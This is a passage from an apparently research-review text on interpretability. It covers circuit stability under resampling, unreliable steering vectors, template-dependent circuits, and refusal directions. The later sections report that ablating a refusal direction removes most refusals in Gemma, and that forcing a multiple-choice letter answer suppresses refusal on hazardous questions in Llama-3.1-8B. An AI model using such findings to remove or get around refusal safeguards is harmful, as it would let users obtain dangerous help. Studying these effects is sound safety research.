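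With this approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Both were generally smaller than in the exact measurements, but the mean fell by more. Part of the spread in approximate scores therefore comes from error in the method, so a study that reports only those scores will tend to overstate how much the model itself varies between prompts.

### From variable effects to unstable circuits

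Averaging over prompts reduces this variation quickly. If an edge has a CV of 0.5, its average over 100 independent prompts has a standard error of 0.5/√100, or 5% of the mean. But to find a circuit, researchers must also decide which edges to keep, and a small error in the average can move a weak edge across the cutoff.

Méloux and colleagues compared circuits with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of edges that two circuits share by the number that appear in at least one of them:

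$$J(E_1, E_2) = \frac{|E_1 \cap E_2|}{|E_1 \cup E_2|}$$

If two circuits have 20 edges each and share 14 of them, they have 26 distinct edges in total, so their index is 14/26, or 0.54. That is lower than the 70% of its edges that each circuit shares with the other.

Méloux and colleagues varied the prompts in three ways. They used bootstrap resampling, which draws prompts at random from the original dataset with repeats allowed, so each new dataset omits about 37% of the original prompts. They also generated new datasets with the program that produces the task's prompts, and they paraphrased the prompts. For each new dataset, they searched for a circuit again, using a refined version of the gradient method that averages gradients at several points between the clean and corrupted prompts. The table gives the mean Jaccard index between the resulting circuits.

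| Model and task | Bootstrap | New data | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, names | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, names | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, names | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, years | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, years | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| GPT-2 small, verb agreement | 1.00 | 1.00 | not run |
| Llama-3.2-1B, verb agreement | 0.66 | 0.80 | not run |
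| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, verb agreement | 0.69 | 0.77 | not run |
| Average | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 |

The averages cover different rows. On the five rows that have all three figures, the average is 0.43 for bootstrap resampling and 0.75 and 0.80 for the other two, a wider gap than in the original averages. The perfect scores for GPT-2 small on verb agreement are not very informative, because that circuit typically had a single edge.

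Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest requiring a mean index above 0.8 under bootstrap resampling before calling a circuit stable. Only the one-edge circuit meets this threshold.

### Why resampling changed the circuits more than paraphrasing

Oddly, reusing the same prompts changes a circuit more than rewording them does. Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual edges vary with sampling noise, while the general mechanism is more robust to changes in meaning and wording.

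That can't be the whole explanation. In theory, two bootstrap samples differ about as much as two fresh samples of the same size from the same source. New data should then have given roughly the same overlap as resampling, but the figures for Llama-3.2-1B on the names task are 0.86 and 0.39. The new datasets probably differed from the original in some other way, such as size. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026), a study of image models, found that circuits become steadily more stable as the dataset grows.

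The error rates also suggest a difference between the datasets. On the names task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the circuit found on the original dataset disagreed with the full model on 69% of prompts. Circuits from bootstrap samples also disagreed on 69%, while circuits from new data disagreed on 22%. Resampling therefore can't have caused the higher error, though Méloux and colleagues take that error as a sign that circuits do not generalise well even to small changes in the data.

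Paraphrasing may also change the prompts less than sampling new examples does. If a reworded prompt keeps its names and years, all the paraphrased datasets share the same underlying examples, which removes most of the noise from choosing examples. The results are good evidence that circuits from a single dataset can be unstable, but they only weakly support the claim that wording matters less than sampling.

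### Does low overlap mean a different mechanism?

Even an index near 0.5 is far above chance, because a circuit contains few of the possible edges. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) compared circuits for the names task across random seeds and found a median index of 0.53, about 205 times the value expected for random sets of edges of the same sizes. In the median comparison, 93% of the smaller circuit's edges were also in the larger one, so these circuits differed mostly in their number of edges.

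Circuits with different edges can also behave alike. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that circuits with an overlap index as low as 0.37 produced equivalent outputs, and that within a model, the overlap between two circuits barely predicted whether one would work on the other's prompts. Even for one kind of prompt, between 27% and 79% of edges appeared in only one or two of three searches. The paper recommends keeping only the edges that appear in at least two.

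Better methods can reduce the instability. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and found more consistent circuits with a new scoring method than with the one Méloux and colleagues used. It analysed each template separately because different templates activated different circuits. *Certified Circuits* (2026) changed the selection rule so that the search abstains on borderline components. On image models, the mean overlap between runs with different random seeds was 0.973, but those runs used the same data, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the bootstrap results.

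Méloux and colleagues also tested only models with up to about 1 billion parameters, on three tasks that all follow fairly rigid rules, and they measured exact effects only in GPT-2 small. The index counts every edge equally, so a circuit can score badly even when its most important edges stay the same and only minor ones change. They did not test refusal, which is less rule-bound and usually studied by intervening on a direction rather than on edges.

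### Steering some prompts the wrong way

Steering experiments measure the variation between prompts more directly. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic study of this variation. It tested Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat on 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions about behaviours such as seeking power or accepting correction. A question in a dataset on short-sightedness, for example, might offer the model a choice between 10 dollars now and 100 dollars in a week.

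For each dataset, they computed a difference-in-means steering vector: the mean activation when the prompt ended with the answer that shows the behaviour, minus the mean when it ended with the other answer. They then scaled the vector by each of seven multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5, added it to the model's activations on different questions from the same dataset, and measured the logit difference between the answer that shows the behaviour and the other answer.

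A prompt's steerability is the slope of the best-fit straight line through its seven values. It measures the vector's effect on that prompt per unit of steering strength. A negative slope means the vector pushes the model away from the behaviour it is supposed to encourage.

Every dataset contained some prompts with negative slopes, and in several datasets almost half the prompts had them. In some datasets the slopes formed two separate clusters, one of them sometimes negative, which suggests that the vector has real and opposite effects on two groups of prompts. The near-half share alone would not suggest this, because an ineffective vector could also produce it by nudging about half the prompts slightly in each direction.

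The order of the answers explains part of this variation. The vector often worked much better when the answer showing the behaviour had a particular letter, A or B, and the favoured letter differed between datasets. This happened even though Tan and colleagues had randomised the letters, which should have kept the vector from simply encoding a preference for one of them. The same happened with "Yes" and "No". In some datasets, the answer's letter and whether it was "Yes" or "No" explained a large share of the variation, but in others most of it remained unexplained.

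Balancing the labels doesn't solve the problem, because the average can hide opposite effects. Suppose the slope is 3 when the intended answer is B and −1 when it is A. Evaluation sets with the same questions could then give an average slope of 3 if the intended answer is always B, −1 if it is always A, and 1 if the labels are balanced. In the balanced set, the effect would go the wrong way on half the prompts.

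Later work found a similar share of reversals. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 of these datasets and found that steering shifted the logits the wrong way on about a third of prompts. The share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. Many of these shifts would not change the model's answer.

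Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), tested steering vectors computed from seven prompt formats, some with added instructions or worked examples. Even on the six datasets where steering worked best, with average shifts of 2.12 to 3.15 logits, steering moved between 9.5% and 22.5% of prompts the wrong way, depending on the format. The vectors had similar average effects but often pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86.

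Vectors for the same behaviour also affected different prompts, even when their average effects looked similar, as with the invented directions A and B. For many pairs of formats, the average effects on the 36 datasets correlated above 0.8. The correlations on individual prompts were much more mixed, and some were negative.

*Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) reports that about a quarter of prompts showed no meaningful shift at standard steering strengths. Stronger steering, with a multiplier of 8, almost always moved the logits but often made the model's text incoherent or off-topic.

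### When the system prompt changes

Tan and colleagues also tested whether vectors still work when the surrounding instructions change. They added sentences that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, such as "You believe you are being watched by humans", either as the system prompt or at the start of the user's message. In some tests, they extracted the vector from prompts with the default instructions. In others, they extracted it from prompts whose system prompt encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, then tested it on prompts whose user message did the opposite.

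Datasets that steered well under the original instructions usually steered well under the new ones (rank correlation 0.891 for Llama and 0.694 for Qwen). But steering was weaker on average under the new instructions, particularly in Qwen. Rank correlation can miss such a loss because it depends only on the order of the datasets, and would still be 1 if every effect halved.

Vectors transferred somewhat less well when the new instructions changed the model's unsteered behaviour more. The rank correlation between this change and the vector's relative effectiveness was −0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen. The relationship is modest but inconvenient, because people often want to steer a model towards something it wouldn't otherwise do.

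### What predicts an unreliable vector?

Steerability depends more on the dataset than on the model. Tan and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.769 between the two models' average slopes on the same datasets, although the models differ in size and training. It may therefore be possible to spot an unreliable vector from its extraction set, before steering the model.

Braun tested two properties of the extraction set. The first is directional agreement. Each pair of prompts gives a difference $\delta_i$ between two activations, and the steering vector $s$ is the average of these differences. Directional agreement is their average cosine similarity to the vector:

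$$\bar{c} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\delta_i^{\top} s}{\|\delta_i\|\,\|s\|}$$

The steering vector is the average of these differences, and it represents them well when they point in similar directions. When their directions vary widely, they partly cancel. In the most steerable datasets, a typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector, and in the least steerable it was more than four times as long. If all the differences had equal length, their average cosine with the steering vector would be about 0.5 in the most steerable datasets and below 0.25 in the least steerable.

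The second property is separability, which is how far apart the two groups of activations lie along the steering vector, relative to the spread within each group. Across the 36 datasets, higher values of either property had statistically significant correlations with larger average effects and fewer reversed prompts. A shortage of data doesn't seem to explain the poor vectors. Braun used 250 pairs, and for most datasets a vector computed from only 150 had a cosine similarity above 0.95 to one computed from 500.

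Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, measured the strength of such relationships in six newer models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, using 38 datasets. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the steering vector divided by the total variance of the activations within the two groups:

$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\|s\|^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^+) + \mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^-)}$$

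Here $\Sigma^+$ and $\Sigma^-$ are the covariance matrices of the two groups, and the trace adds up the variances in all dimensions. The correlation between this ratio and steerability ranged from 0.69 to 0.82 across the six models, and for directional agreement it ranged from 0.63 to 0.82. With all models combined, the ratio's correlation was 0.76, so it accounts for about 58% of the variance. The correlation was still 0.74 after controlling for differences between datasets, but the rank correlation was only 0.56.

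To see why the ratio works, Bhattarai and Alhanai built artificial activations from a known feature direction and random other features. The more closely the computed vector matched the true direction, the higher the ratio tended to be (rank correlation 0.91). A low ratio in a real model may therefore mean that the vector also reflects other properties of the prompts.

These correlations concern the average effect on a dataset. Only Braun's analysis, which used a single older model, links the geometry to the share of prompts on which the effect is reversed. Neither study provides a way to predict which prompts those will be. Both used multiple-choice questions, so the figures may not apply to refusals in free text.

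A higher score doesn't guarantee a better vector either. When Braun added instructions to the extraction prompts, the activation differences agreed much more closely, and for most datasets as few as 10 pairs gave a stable vector. Yet these vectors were not meaningfully more reliable than the others. The added instructions probably caused some of this agreement, because if every pair contrasts the same two instructions, the differences will be similar whether or not they capture the behaviour itself.

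## Do templated and natural prompts give the same answer?

Most of the circuit studies described so far used sentences generated from templates. Users phrase their prompts freely, so a circuit or direction that works on only one template is of little use for predicting the model's behaviour. Researchers have compared templates with each other far more often than with natural text, and their results look contradictory. Some researchers find separate circuits for different templates, while others find one circuit that works on nearly all of them.

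### What templates offer and what they cost

Templates make it easy to patch, or swap, an activation between two prompts because the prompts' tokens line up. "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet" differ only in the number of the subject, so any change in the next word must come from that difference. The answer is a single token, "is" or "are", so researchers can compare its probability after one run and don't have to judge, for example, whether a paragraph counts as a refusal. A program can also balance possible confounders, such as how often the second noun is plural.

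Templated prompts vary less than natural ones. To keep tokens aligned across prompts, researchers often use only words that are a single token. The important words always come in the same few arrangements, and the text around them hardly changes. This makes it hard to tell whether a component responds to the task or to the surrounding text.

Researchers often interpret a neuron by looking at the sentences that activate it most. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2021) found that this method can mislead when the sentences come from a single collection of text. A neuron in BERT, an early language model, could seem to encode one simple concept on one collection and a different concept on another. Across four collections, the average neuron showed about 2.5 patterns. Directions in activation space had the same problem, though some kept their meaning across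 collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues attributed the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to the collections, each of which covers only a small share of possible English sentences.

Their study was about what activates a neuron or direction. It left open whether the effect of intervening also changes with the dataset.

### Separate circuits for separate templates

In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher looked for a separate circuit on each prompt instead of one circuit for a whole dataset. They used 1,000 prompts, written in several templates, that test whether GPT-2 small makes a verb agree with its subject. On each prompt, they scored every connection and kept the highest-scoring ones. They chose a circuit size at which the average error was below 20% of the full model's response, then compared the circuits using the Jaccard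 index.

The prompts fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, but circuits from different groups shared almost no connections. Circuits also depended on the template in Pythia-160M, another small model. Both models showed this dependence on the names task and the task of completing a range of years as well. On the names task, GPT-2 small did not reach the 20% mark even with 6,000 connections, about a fifth of all those possible.

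Wu, Tonin and Cevher conclude that finding one circuit for a whole task may be impossible, because people can word a task in endlessly many ways. They also warn that steering a circuit found on some templates may have unpredictable effects on others. In one example, they took the circuit found on "The senators like to watch television shows and" and tested it on "The teachers the parent". On the second prompt, the full model favoured the right kind of verb by 0.120 in probability, but with the first prompt's circuit it favoured the wrong kind by 0.224. The circuits found on the two prompts had an overlap index of only 0.126.

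Wu, Tonin and Cevher interpret the negative score as the circuit pushing the model toward the wrong verb. A milder explanation is that the borrowed circuit failed to carry the change from "parents" to "parent". That would also make the score negative, because every connection outside the circuit keeps its value from the corrupted prompt, "The teachers the parents", which calls for the opposite verb. The transfer worked fairly well in the other direction. The circuit from "The teachers the parent" scored 0.257 on the sentence about senators, compared with 0.353 for the full model.

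The two sentences also pose different problems. In the sentence about senators, the subject comes several words before the verb, so the model has to carry the subject's number forward. In "The teachers the parent", the noun that determines the verb is the last word, where the model makes its prediction. The model could plausibly use different connections for the two, which may explain some of the split between templates. Wu, Tonin and Cevher suggest that a task could instead mean a set of prompts that engage the same circuit.

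### Would a sparser model merge its circuits?

Some researchers train models in which most weights are zero, and Wu, Tonin and Cevher also tested this as a possible remedy. These models have smaller circuits, possibly because the model has to reuse one circuit for every template.

Researchers used two Python tasks to test whether a sparse model's circuits for different templates overlap more than an ordinary model's. In one task, the model closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the other, it chooses what follows "else" or "elif". One sparse model, with 3.7 million nonzero weights out of 110 million, showed no more overlap than an ordinary model with a similar training result. The mean overlap on the quotation task was 0.312 for the sparse model and 0.369 for the ordinary one, and on the other task it was 0.392 and 0.393.

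Among the sparse models, those with fewer nonzero weights had more overlap between templates, up to 0.342 on the quotation task and 0.450 on the other. But the overlap between circuits for different tasks rose by a comparable amount, so the sparsest models may use the same few parts whatever the task or template.

These figures are much higher than the near-zero overlap in GPT-2 small. The circuits contained about 5.2% of all connections, and two random sets of that size would have an index of about 0.03. The circuits for different templates in these models therefore share many connections, but far from all of them.

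### Extreme scores on single prompts

A circuit can look terrible on one prompt and good on the next, even within a template. Wu, Tonin and Cevher measured this with unfaithfulness:

$$U = \left|\,1 - \frac{Q_{\text{circuit}}}{Q_{\text{model}}}\,\right|$$

Here $Q$ is the change in the measured behaviour between the corrupted and the clean prompt. A perfect circuit has $U = 0$. $U$ reached 20 on one agreement prompt, while most prompts from the same template had low values. For that prompt, a circuit with 31 connections scored 0.267, but some larger circuits scored around 80.

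These extreme scores came mostly from small denominators, as the extreme percentages for the names circuit probably did. Prompts with a small $Q_{\text{model}}$ tended to have the worst values of $U$ but the smallest absolute gaps. A circuit chosen for a whole dataset may suit some prompts badly, but the extreme scores appeared even when each prompt had its own circuit.

The denominator is only part of the explanation. On prompts with a weak response, importance was spread over more connections, so a circuit of a given size captured a smaller share of it. When the response was stronger, the most important connections contributed much more and the minor ones only slightly more. A template with a weak response can therefore seem to have a poor circuit even if the model handles it in the usual way. Absolute gaps, or the ratio of averages that Wang's team used, avoid most of this problem.

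Small denominators affect the faithfulness scores, but they don't explain the near-zero overlap between templates, which is a comparison of the connections themselves.

### The same heads, with different inputs

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces circuits on single prompts with a different method. It needs no comparison prompt, so the choice of comparison can't explain the results. An attention head compares the activation at the current token with the activations at earlier ones, and this determines which earlier token it reads from. The method splits these activations into contributions from earlier components, then removes the largest contributions until the head stops attending to that token. The removed contributions are the signals that caused the head to attend there. The method then does the same for the heads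 that sent those signals, working backwards through the model.

The prompts for the names task used two orders of the names and 15 wordings. In GPT-2 small, the circuits for these prompts fell into two clear clusters, one for each order, and wording made little visible difference. In Pythia-160M, the circuits formed many smaller clusters, grouped by wording. A set of templates that covers the important variation for one model can therefore miss it for another.

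In GPT-2 small, both clusters used head L9H9, which copies a name to the output. But the signals that directed its attention differed so much between the two name orders that their cosine similarity was negative. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the answer is the second name of the pair. Four heads marked "Kelly" with a feature automatically described as "second item in a parallel pair", and L9H9 attended to that feature. In "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", the answer is the first name, so this feature would direct attention to the wrong one, and the model instead relied on more general cues about repetition and sentence structure.

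A language model wrote these descriptions, and Franco and colleagues treat them as suggestive. In GPT-2 small, 63% of the signals had a description that passed a statistical test, compared with 31% in the larger Gemma-2 2B. But the clusters do not depend on the descriptions.

The same pattern appeared across languages. The multilingual model mGPT used shared components for the English, Spanish, French and Portuguese versions of the task, but many signals were specific to one language. Its circuits clustered first by name order and then by language. Someone who compared only the lists of heads would have missed both differences.

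### Vectors that carry the format with them

If the same heads can send different signals on different prompts, a vector built from their outputs may work only on prompts like those it came from. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, tested this with function vectors. Given a prompt with the examples "hot → cold" and "big → small", a model can infer that it should give opposites, an ability called in-context learning. A function vector is the sum of the outputs of the few heads that matter most for the right answer. Adding it to the activations on another prompt can make the model perform the same task. Earlier work had found that these vectors transfer to other prompts and even natural text, so many researchers took them to represent the task itself.

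Opiełka and colleagues tested four models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families on seven concepts, including opposites, synonyms, categories and plurals. They wrote prompts for each concept in three formats: open-ended examples in English, open-ended examples in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions in English. Each combination of concept and format had 50 prompts, for a total of 1,050.

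Prompt format affected function vectors more than the concept did. Vectors for the same concept were nearly perpendicular when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts. Vectors from the same type of format had a mean cosine similarity of 0.90 in Llama 3.1 70B.

To look for something more stable, Opiełka and colleagues chose heads whose outputs are similar whenever two prompts share a concept, whatever the format. They added up those heads' outputs to get a "concept vector". In all four models, the top five heads by this criterion included none of the top five by the earlier one.

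The comparison of the two kinds of vector used deliberately ambiguous prompts. Each prompt gave three examples of one concept, such as opposites, then two translations from English to French, then a new word. For the word "salty", Llama 3.1 70B without steering assigned a probability of 49% to the start of the French word for "salty" and 2% to "sweet". The table shows which tokens' probabilities adding a vector for opposites raised most, in percentage points.

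| Prompts that the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open-ended, French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple choice, English | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

The function vector from French prompts pushed the model towards French opposites, whose first tokens are "su" and "dou" (as in *sucré* and *doux*). The one from multiple-choice prompts mostly made it open a bracket, as if it were about to list an option. The concept vector promoted "sweet" in all three cases.

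Concept vectors were more stable across formats, but they generally had smaller effects than function vectors when the extraction and test formats matched, and they did very little on prompts without examples. An experimenter who extracts and tests in one format would therefore choose the function vector, and might then find that it works less well in another format. The pull towards French was substantial only in the larger models.

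Opiełka and colleagues also patched activations from one prompt format into another, and still identified the attention heads that produce the function vectors. So the same heads had the causal effect across formats, although the function vectors themselves did not carry over.

### Refusal in multiple-choice and open-ended questions

A change of format can also remove the behaviour that researchers want to explain. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* compares multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same questions on hazardous subjects. Llama-3.1-8B refused a substantial share of the open-ended questions but almost none of the multiple-choice ones. For questions it usually refused in open-ended form, its activations aligned with the refusal direction about three times as strongly in that form as in the multiple-choice form, where alignment was close to that of harmless prompts. The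 instruction to answer with a letter was the main cause of the drop in refusals, whether it appeared in the system prompt or the user's message.

The study also found that ablating the heads that most strongly promoted the answer letters restored some of the tendency to refuse, while ablating randomly chosen heads in the same layers had little effect. This suggests that choosing a letter competes with refusing. The evidence is much weaker for Qwen3-8B, where the direction barely separated the formats and few questions led to refusals.

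The study measured refusal differently in the two versions. For multiple choice, it counted a refusal whenever the most likely next token wasn't a letter, while for open-ended questions it searched the generated text for refusal phrases. The difference in activations doesn't depend on either measure, though, and it supports the same conclusion.

The direction's mediation effect would be close to zero on the multiple-choice version, because there is almost no refusal to remove, but it could be large on the open-ended version. An evaluation set with many multiple-choice questions would make the direction look unimportant to refusal in general.

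### A circuit that works on other sentences

There is also good evidence for transfer. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) found a circuit for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1b with only 18 neurons and one attention head. They used sentences with a phrase between subject and verb, such as sentences that begin "The key to the cabinet". Ten neurons process the subject's number, the head carries it to the position before the verb, and eight neurons there help choose the verb.

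They measured the circuit's effect in two ways. Let $G$ be the model's average preference for the right verb, as a log ratio of probabilities. Necessity is the share of this preference that disappears when the circuit's activations are set to their averages. Sufficiency is how far the model moves towards the opposite verb when the circuit's activations come from the sentence with the other subject number:

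$$\mathrm{Nec} = \frac{G - G_{\text{avg}}}{G}, \qquad \mathrm{Suff} = \frac{G - G_{\text{swap}}}{G - G_{\text{other}}}$$

$G_{\text{other}}$ is the preference when the model reads the other sentence in full. On the original template, ablation reduced $G$ from 3.48 to 0.76, so necessity was 78%. Swapping the activations reduced $G$ from 3.48 to −2.29, while $G_{\text{other}}$ was −3.48, so sufficiency was 83%.

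| Sentences | Pairs tested | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase (original template) | 192 | 78% | 83% |
| Relative clause about the subject | 192 | 86% | 89% |
| Relative clause with its own subject | 192 | 76% | 80% |
| Nothing between subject and verb | 32 | 67% | 78% |
| Sentences from Wikipedia articles | 80 | 73% | 82% |

The figures for natural sentences are almost as high as those for the original template. Activations taken from one template could also control the verb in another, so the activation values carried over as well as their location.

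However, the circuit failed when an adverb followed the template. It was weaker on simple sentences, and activations taken from simple sentences had little effect in other templates. This fits the earlier observation about "The teachers the parent". The head in this circuit carries the subject's number to another position, which isn't necessary when the subject comes right before the verb.

The ablation test also favored the circuit somewhat. For every template except the original, Yao and colleagues computed the replacement averages from that template's own test sentences. The necessity results might have been different with the original template's averages. The sufficiency test doesn't use averages, and the circuit did just as well on it.

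### Extra names in the names task

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the names circuit in GPT-2 small on prompts designed to make it fail. In the standard account, the circuit finds the names, removes the repeated one and outputs the other. So Nainani and colleagues repeated both names, by inserting "Mary was happy" between the opening about the pair's trip to a store and the final "John gave a drink to". By the standard account, the model should have failed, but it preferred "Mary" to "John" about 89% of the time.

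Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits on these prompts, and the circuits they found included all the heads of the original. The circuit for the version with two Marys shared 92% of its connections with the original, and the one for the version with three Marys shared 85%. The new connections came from the added words.

The original circuit did much worse as a model of the model. Faithfulness here is the circuit's logit difference divided by the full model's.

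| Prompts | Full model | Original circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Mary twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| Mary three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The extra mentions of Mary interfered with the full model but not the circuit, because the test replaces every connection outside the circuit with an average. This includes the connections from the extra Marys to the heads that detect repeated names. Those heads can then detect only the repeated "John", so the circuit always suppresses the wrong answer. In the full model, head L8H6 divides its attention between the second "Mary" and the second "John", but within the circuit it attends mostly to "John".

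The original circuit's heads carry over to sentences with more names, but the circuit leaves out connections that matter in those sentences. Readers would therefore have concluded that the circuit generalises almost perfectly if the study had reported only the overlap, or that it fails if the study had reported only faithfulness.

### How averaging can hide separate circuits

Méloux and colleagues found high overlap between circuits from paraphrased datasets, about 0.80 on average. This is compatible with the finding of almost no overlap between groups of templates, because they compared averages over whole datasets, while the template finding compares single prompts.

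Suppose a dataset contains two templates, A and B, in shares $w_A$ and $w_B$. The average score of a connection $e$ is

$$\bar{s}(e) = w_A\, s_A(e) + w_B\, s_B(e)$$

In an invented example, the model uses ten connections on template A and ten different ones on template B. Each connection scores 1 on its own template and 0 on the other, and researchers keep every connection whose average score is above 0.2. If half the prompts come from each template, all 20 connections average 0.5 and are included in the circuit. A second dataset with new words but the same mix of templates gives the same 20 connections, so the overlap index between the two datasets is 1. But the overlap index between the two templates is 0, and the model uses only half of the combined circuit on each prompt.

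If 90% of the prompts come from template A, template A's connections average 0.9 and template B's only 0.1. The circuit then contains only the connections for A. It will be just as stable when researchers draw new data with the same mix, but it will fail on every prompt from template B.

Overlap can also be high for other reasons. The index counts a shared connection even if it carries different signals on the two templates, as the inputs to L9H9 did. Some components may also be important for almost any task, as the Python experiments suggest, so it helps to compare the overlap between templates with the overlap between unrelated tasks. If the two overlaps are similar, the overlap between templates is weak evidence for a shared mechanism.

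### When should an effect carry over?

A result seems most likely to transfer to a new prompt when the model still has to move the same information between the same kinds of positions. In most of the agreement sentences in the Pythia-1b study, the words between subject and verb varied, but the model always had to carry the subject's number forward. Reversing the names looks like a smaller change to a human reader, but it made the cue "second of a pair" useless. Similar wording is therefore a poor guide to whether a result will transfer. Researchers should instead identify which cues the model could use on each template, then check that it uses the same ones.

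A vector's effect also depends on the kind of answer the prompt requires. All the agreement templates require a singular or plural verb, so a vector that promotes plural verbs is useful on all of them. The three formats for "salty" require an English word, a French word and an option. A vector made from heads with a strong effect on the next token is likely to include some of that format, which is harmful when the answer should take a different form. The refusal comparison is an extreme case, because one format requires a letter and leaves little room for a refusal.

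The type of test also affects the answer. The strongest evidence against transfer comes from comparing lists of connections, while the strongest evidence for it comes from intervening on one circuit and measuring the behaviour on new sentences. As the previous section described, circuits with low overlap can still produce equivalent outputs. Near-zero overlap between the circuits found with two templates is a good reason to suspect that the effect differs between them, but only an intervention on the second template can show that it does.

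None of this work fully answers whether natural prompts give the same results as templated ones. The agreement study used Wikipedia sentences, but Yao and colleagues wrote the second sentence of each matched pair by hand, and the outcome was still a choice between two verb forms. Most real requests have no naturally occurring matched prompt and no one-word answer.

Steering experiments come closer to real use. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) tested steering vectors for seven behaviours, including refusal, in four models. Effects on two-choice questions predicted effects on new questions in the same format, with a rank correlation of 0.945, but transfer to free text was uneven. A vector may fail in free text because it no longer works inside the model on open-ended prompts, or because a shift in probability between two fixed answers was never a good measure of what the model would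 write. Researchers can separate these explanations by measuring both the probability shift and the behaviour in the generated text on the same open-ended prompts. If the probabilities shift as expected but the text doesn't change, the vector still works inside the model, and the two-choice score was a poor measure of the behaviour.

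## Does a direction found on one kind of request work on others?

Arditi and colleagues computed their refusal direction from English requests for harmful help and tested it on other requests of that kind. Chat models also refuse when a question is incomplete, touches on a political taboo or asks for something they can't do, and they refuse in many languages. Several teams have computed a direction from one of these kinds of request and tested it on others, using questions with no earlier conversation.

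When a test succeeds, researchers sometimes call the direction "universal", which can mean three things. Suppose $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the directions computed from two kinds of request, A and B.

- Both kinds of request yield the same vector, so the cosine similarity between $r_A$ and $r_B$ is close to 1.
- The same vector works on both, so ablating $r_A$ makes the model refuse less often on B as well as on A.
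- The same vector accounts for the same share of the behaviour, so ablating $r_A$ removes as large a fraction of the refusals on B as on A.

Evidence for one of these claims doesn't establish the others. Two perpendicular vectors can both work on B, and a vector that works on both kinds of request can remove nearly all refusals on one but only half on the other.

### Eleven categories of refusal

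*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compares directions for 11 categories of request. Six concern safety and content policy, such as hate speech, help with crimes and professional advice. Two cover requests that exceed the model's abilities or treat it as a person, and two cover questions that are incomplete or have no definite answer. The last comes from XSTest, which tests whether models refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous. Each direction is a difference in means between 32 prompts of one category and 32 harmless prompts.

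In Gemma-2-9B-IT, the cosine similarity between directions from different categories ranged from −0.06 (XSTest and incomplete questions) to 0.92 (hate speech and help with crimes). Within a category, directions from different samples of prompts had an average similarity of about 0.97 or higher. That figure is slightly inflated because some categories had so few prompts that the samples must have overlapped, but sampling noise clearly can't explain the differences between categories.

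Despite these differences, adding any of the 11 directions at full strength made Gemma refuse nearly everything, harmful or harmless. The paper concludes that the directions act as a single control knob. But full strength is a poor test of whether the directions differ, because Gemma refuses nearly everything whichever one is added. At a lower strength, the four directions for incomplete questions, unanswerable questions, missing abilities and personal questions made Gemma refuse 38% to 40% of harmless prompts, while the other seven made it refuse 56% to 82%.

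The directions also changed the reasons Gemma gave for refusing. It always cited its own limits as a machine with the direction from requests that treat it as a person, and always cited harm with a direction from general safety prompts. The effect was weaker in Llama-3-8B. To separate the reason from the subject matter, the researchers rewrote the safety prompts as requests on the same topics that were beyond the model's abilities. The direction from the rewritten prompts raised the number of refusals citing the model's limits from 6 to 26 out of 50, though two of the five other rewrites had no such effect.

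Ablation gave less uniform results. The researchers ablated one safety direction in Gemma and tested the model on 47 prompts per category, all of which it had previously refused. Ablation reduced refusals in every category. It removed all refusals on hate speech and help with crimes, but only 55% of those on requests that treat the model as a person.

In another test, which pooled prompts from all the categories, none of the 11 category directions removed more than about 14% of Gemma's refusals. The direction from WildGuardMix, a general safety dataset, removed less than 2%, while a direction from a different selection of prompts in the same dataset removed 76%. The choice of harmless prompts may matter, because the most successful recipes all used the same harmless set, and the category directions used a different one.

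The paper's main text also reports that a direction extracted from an even mix of all categories removed 70% to 87% of refusals, depending on the model. However, its appendix lists those figures for directions extracted in other ways, and gives averages of only 27% to 46% for the even mixes. This discrepancy weakens the paper's case for a shared core of refusal that any balanced extraction set would capture.

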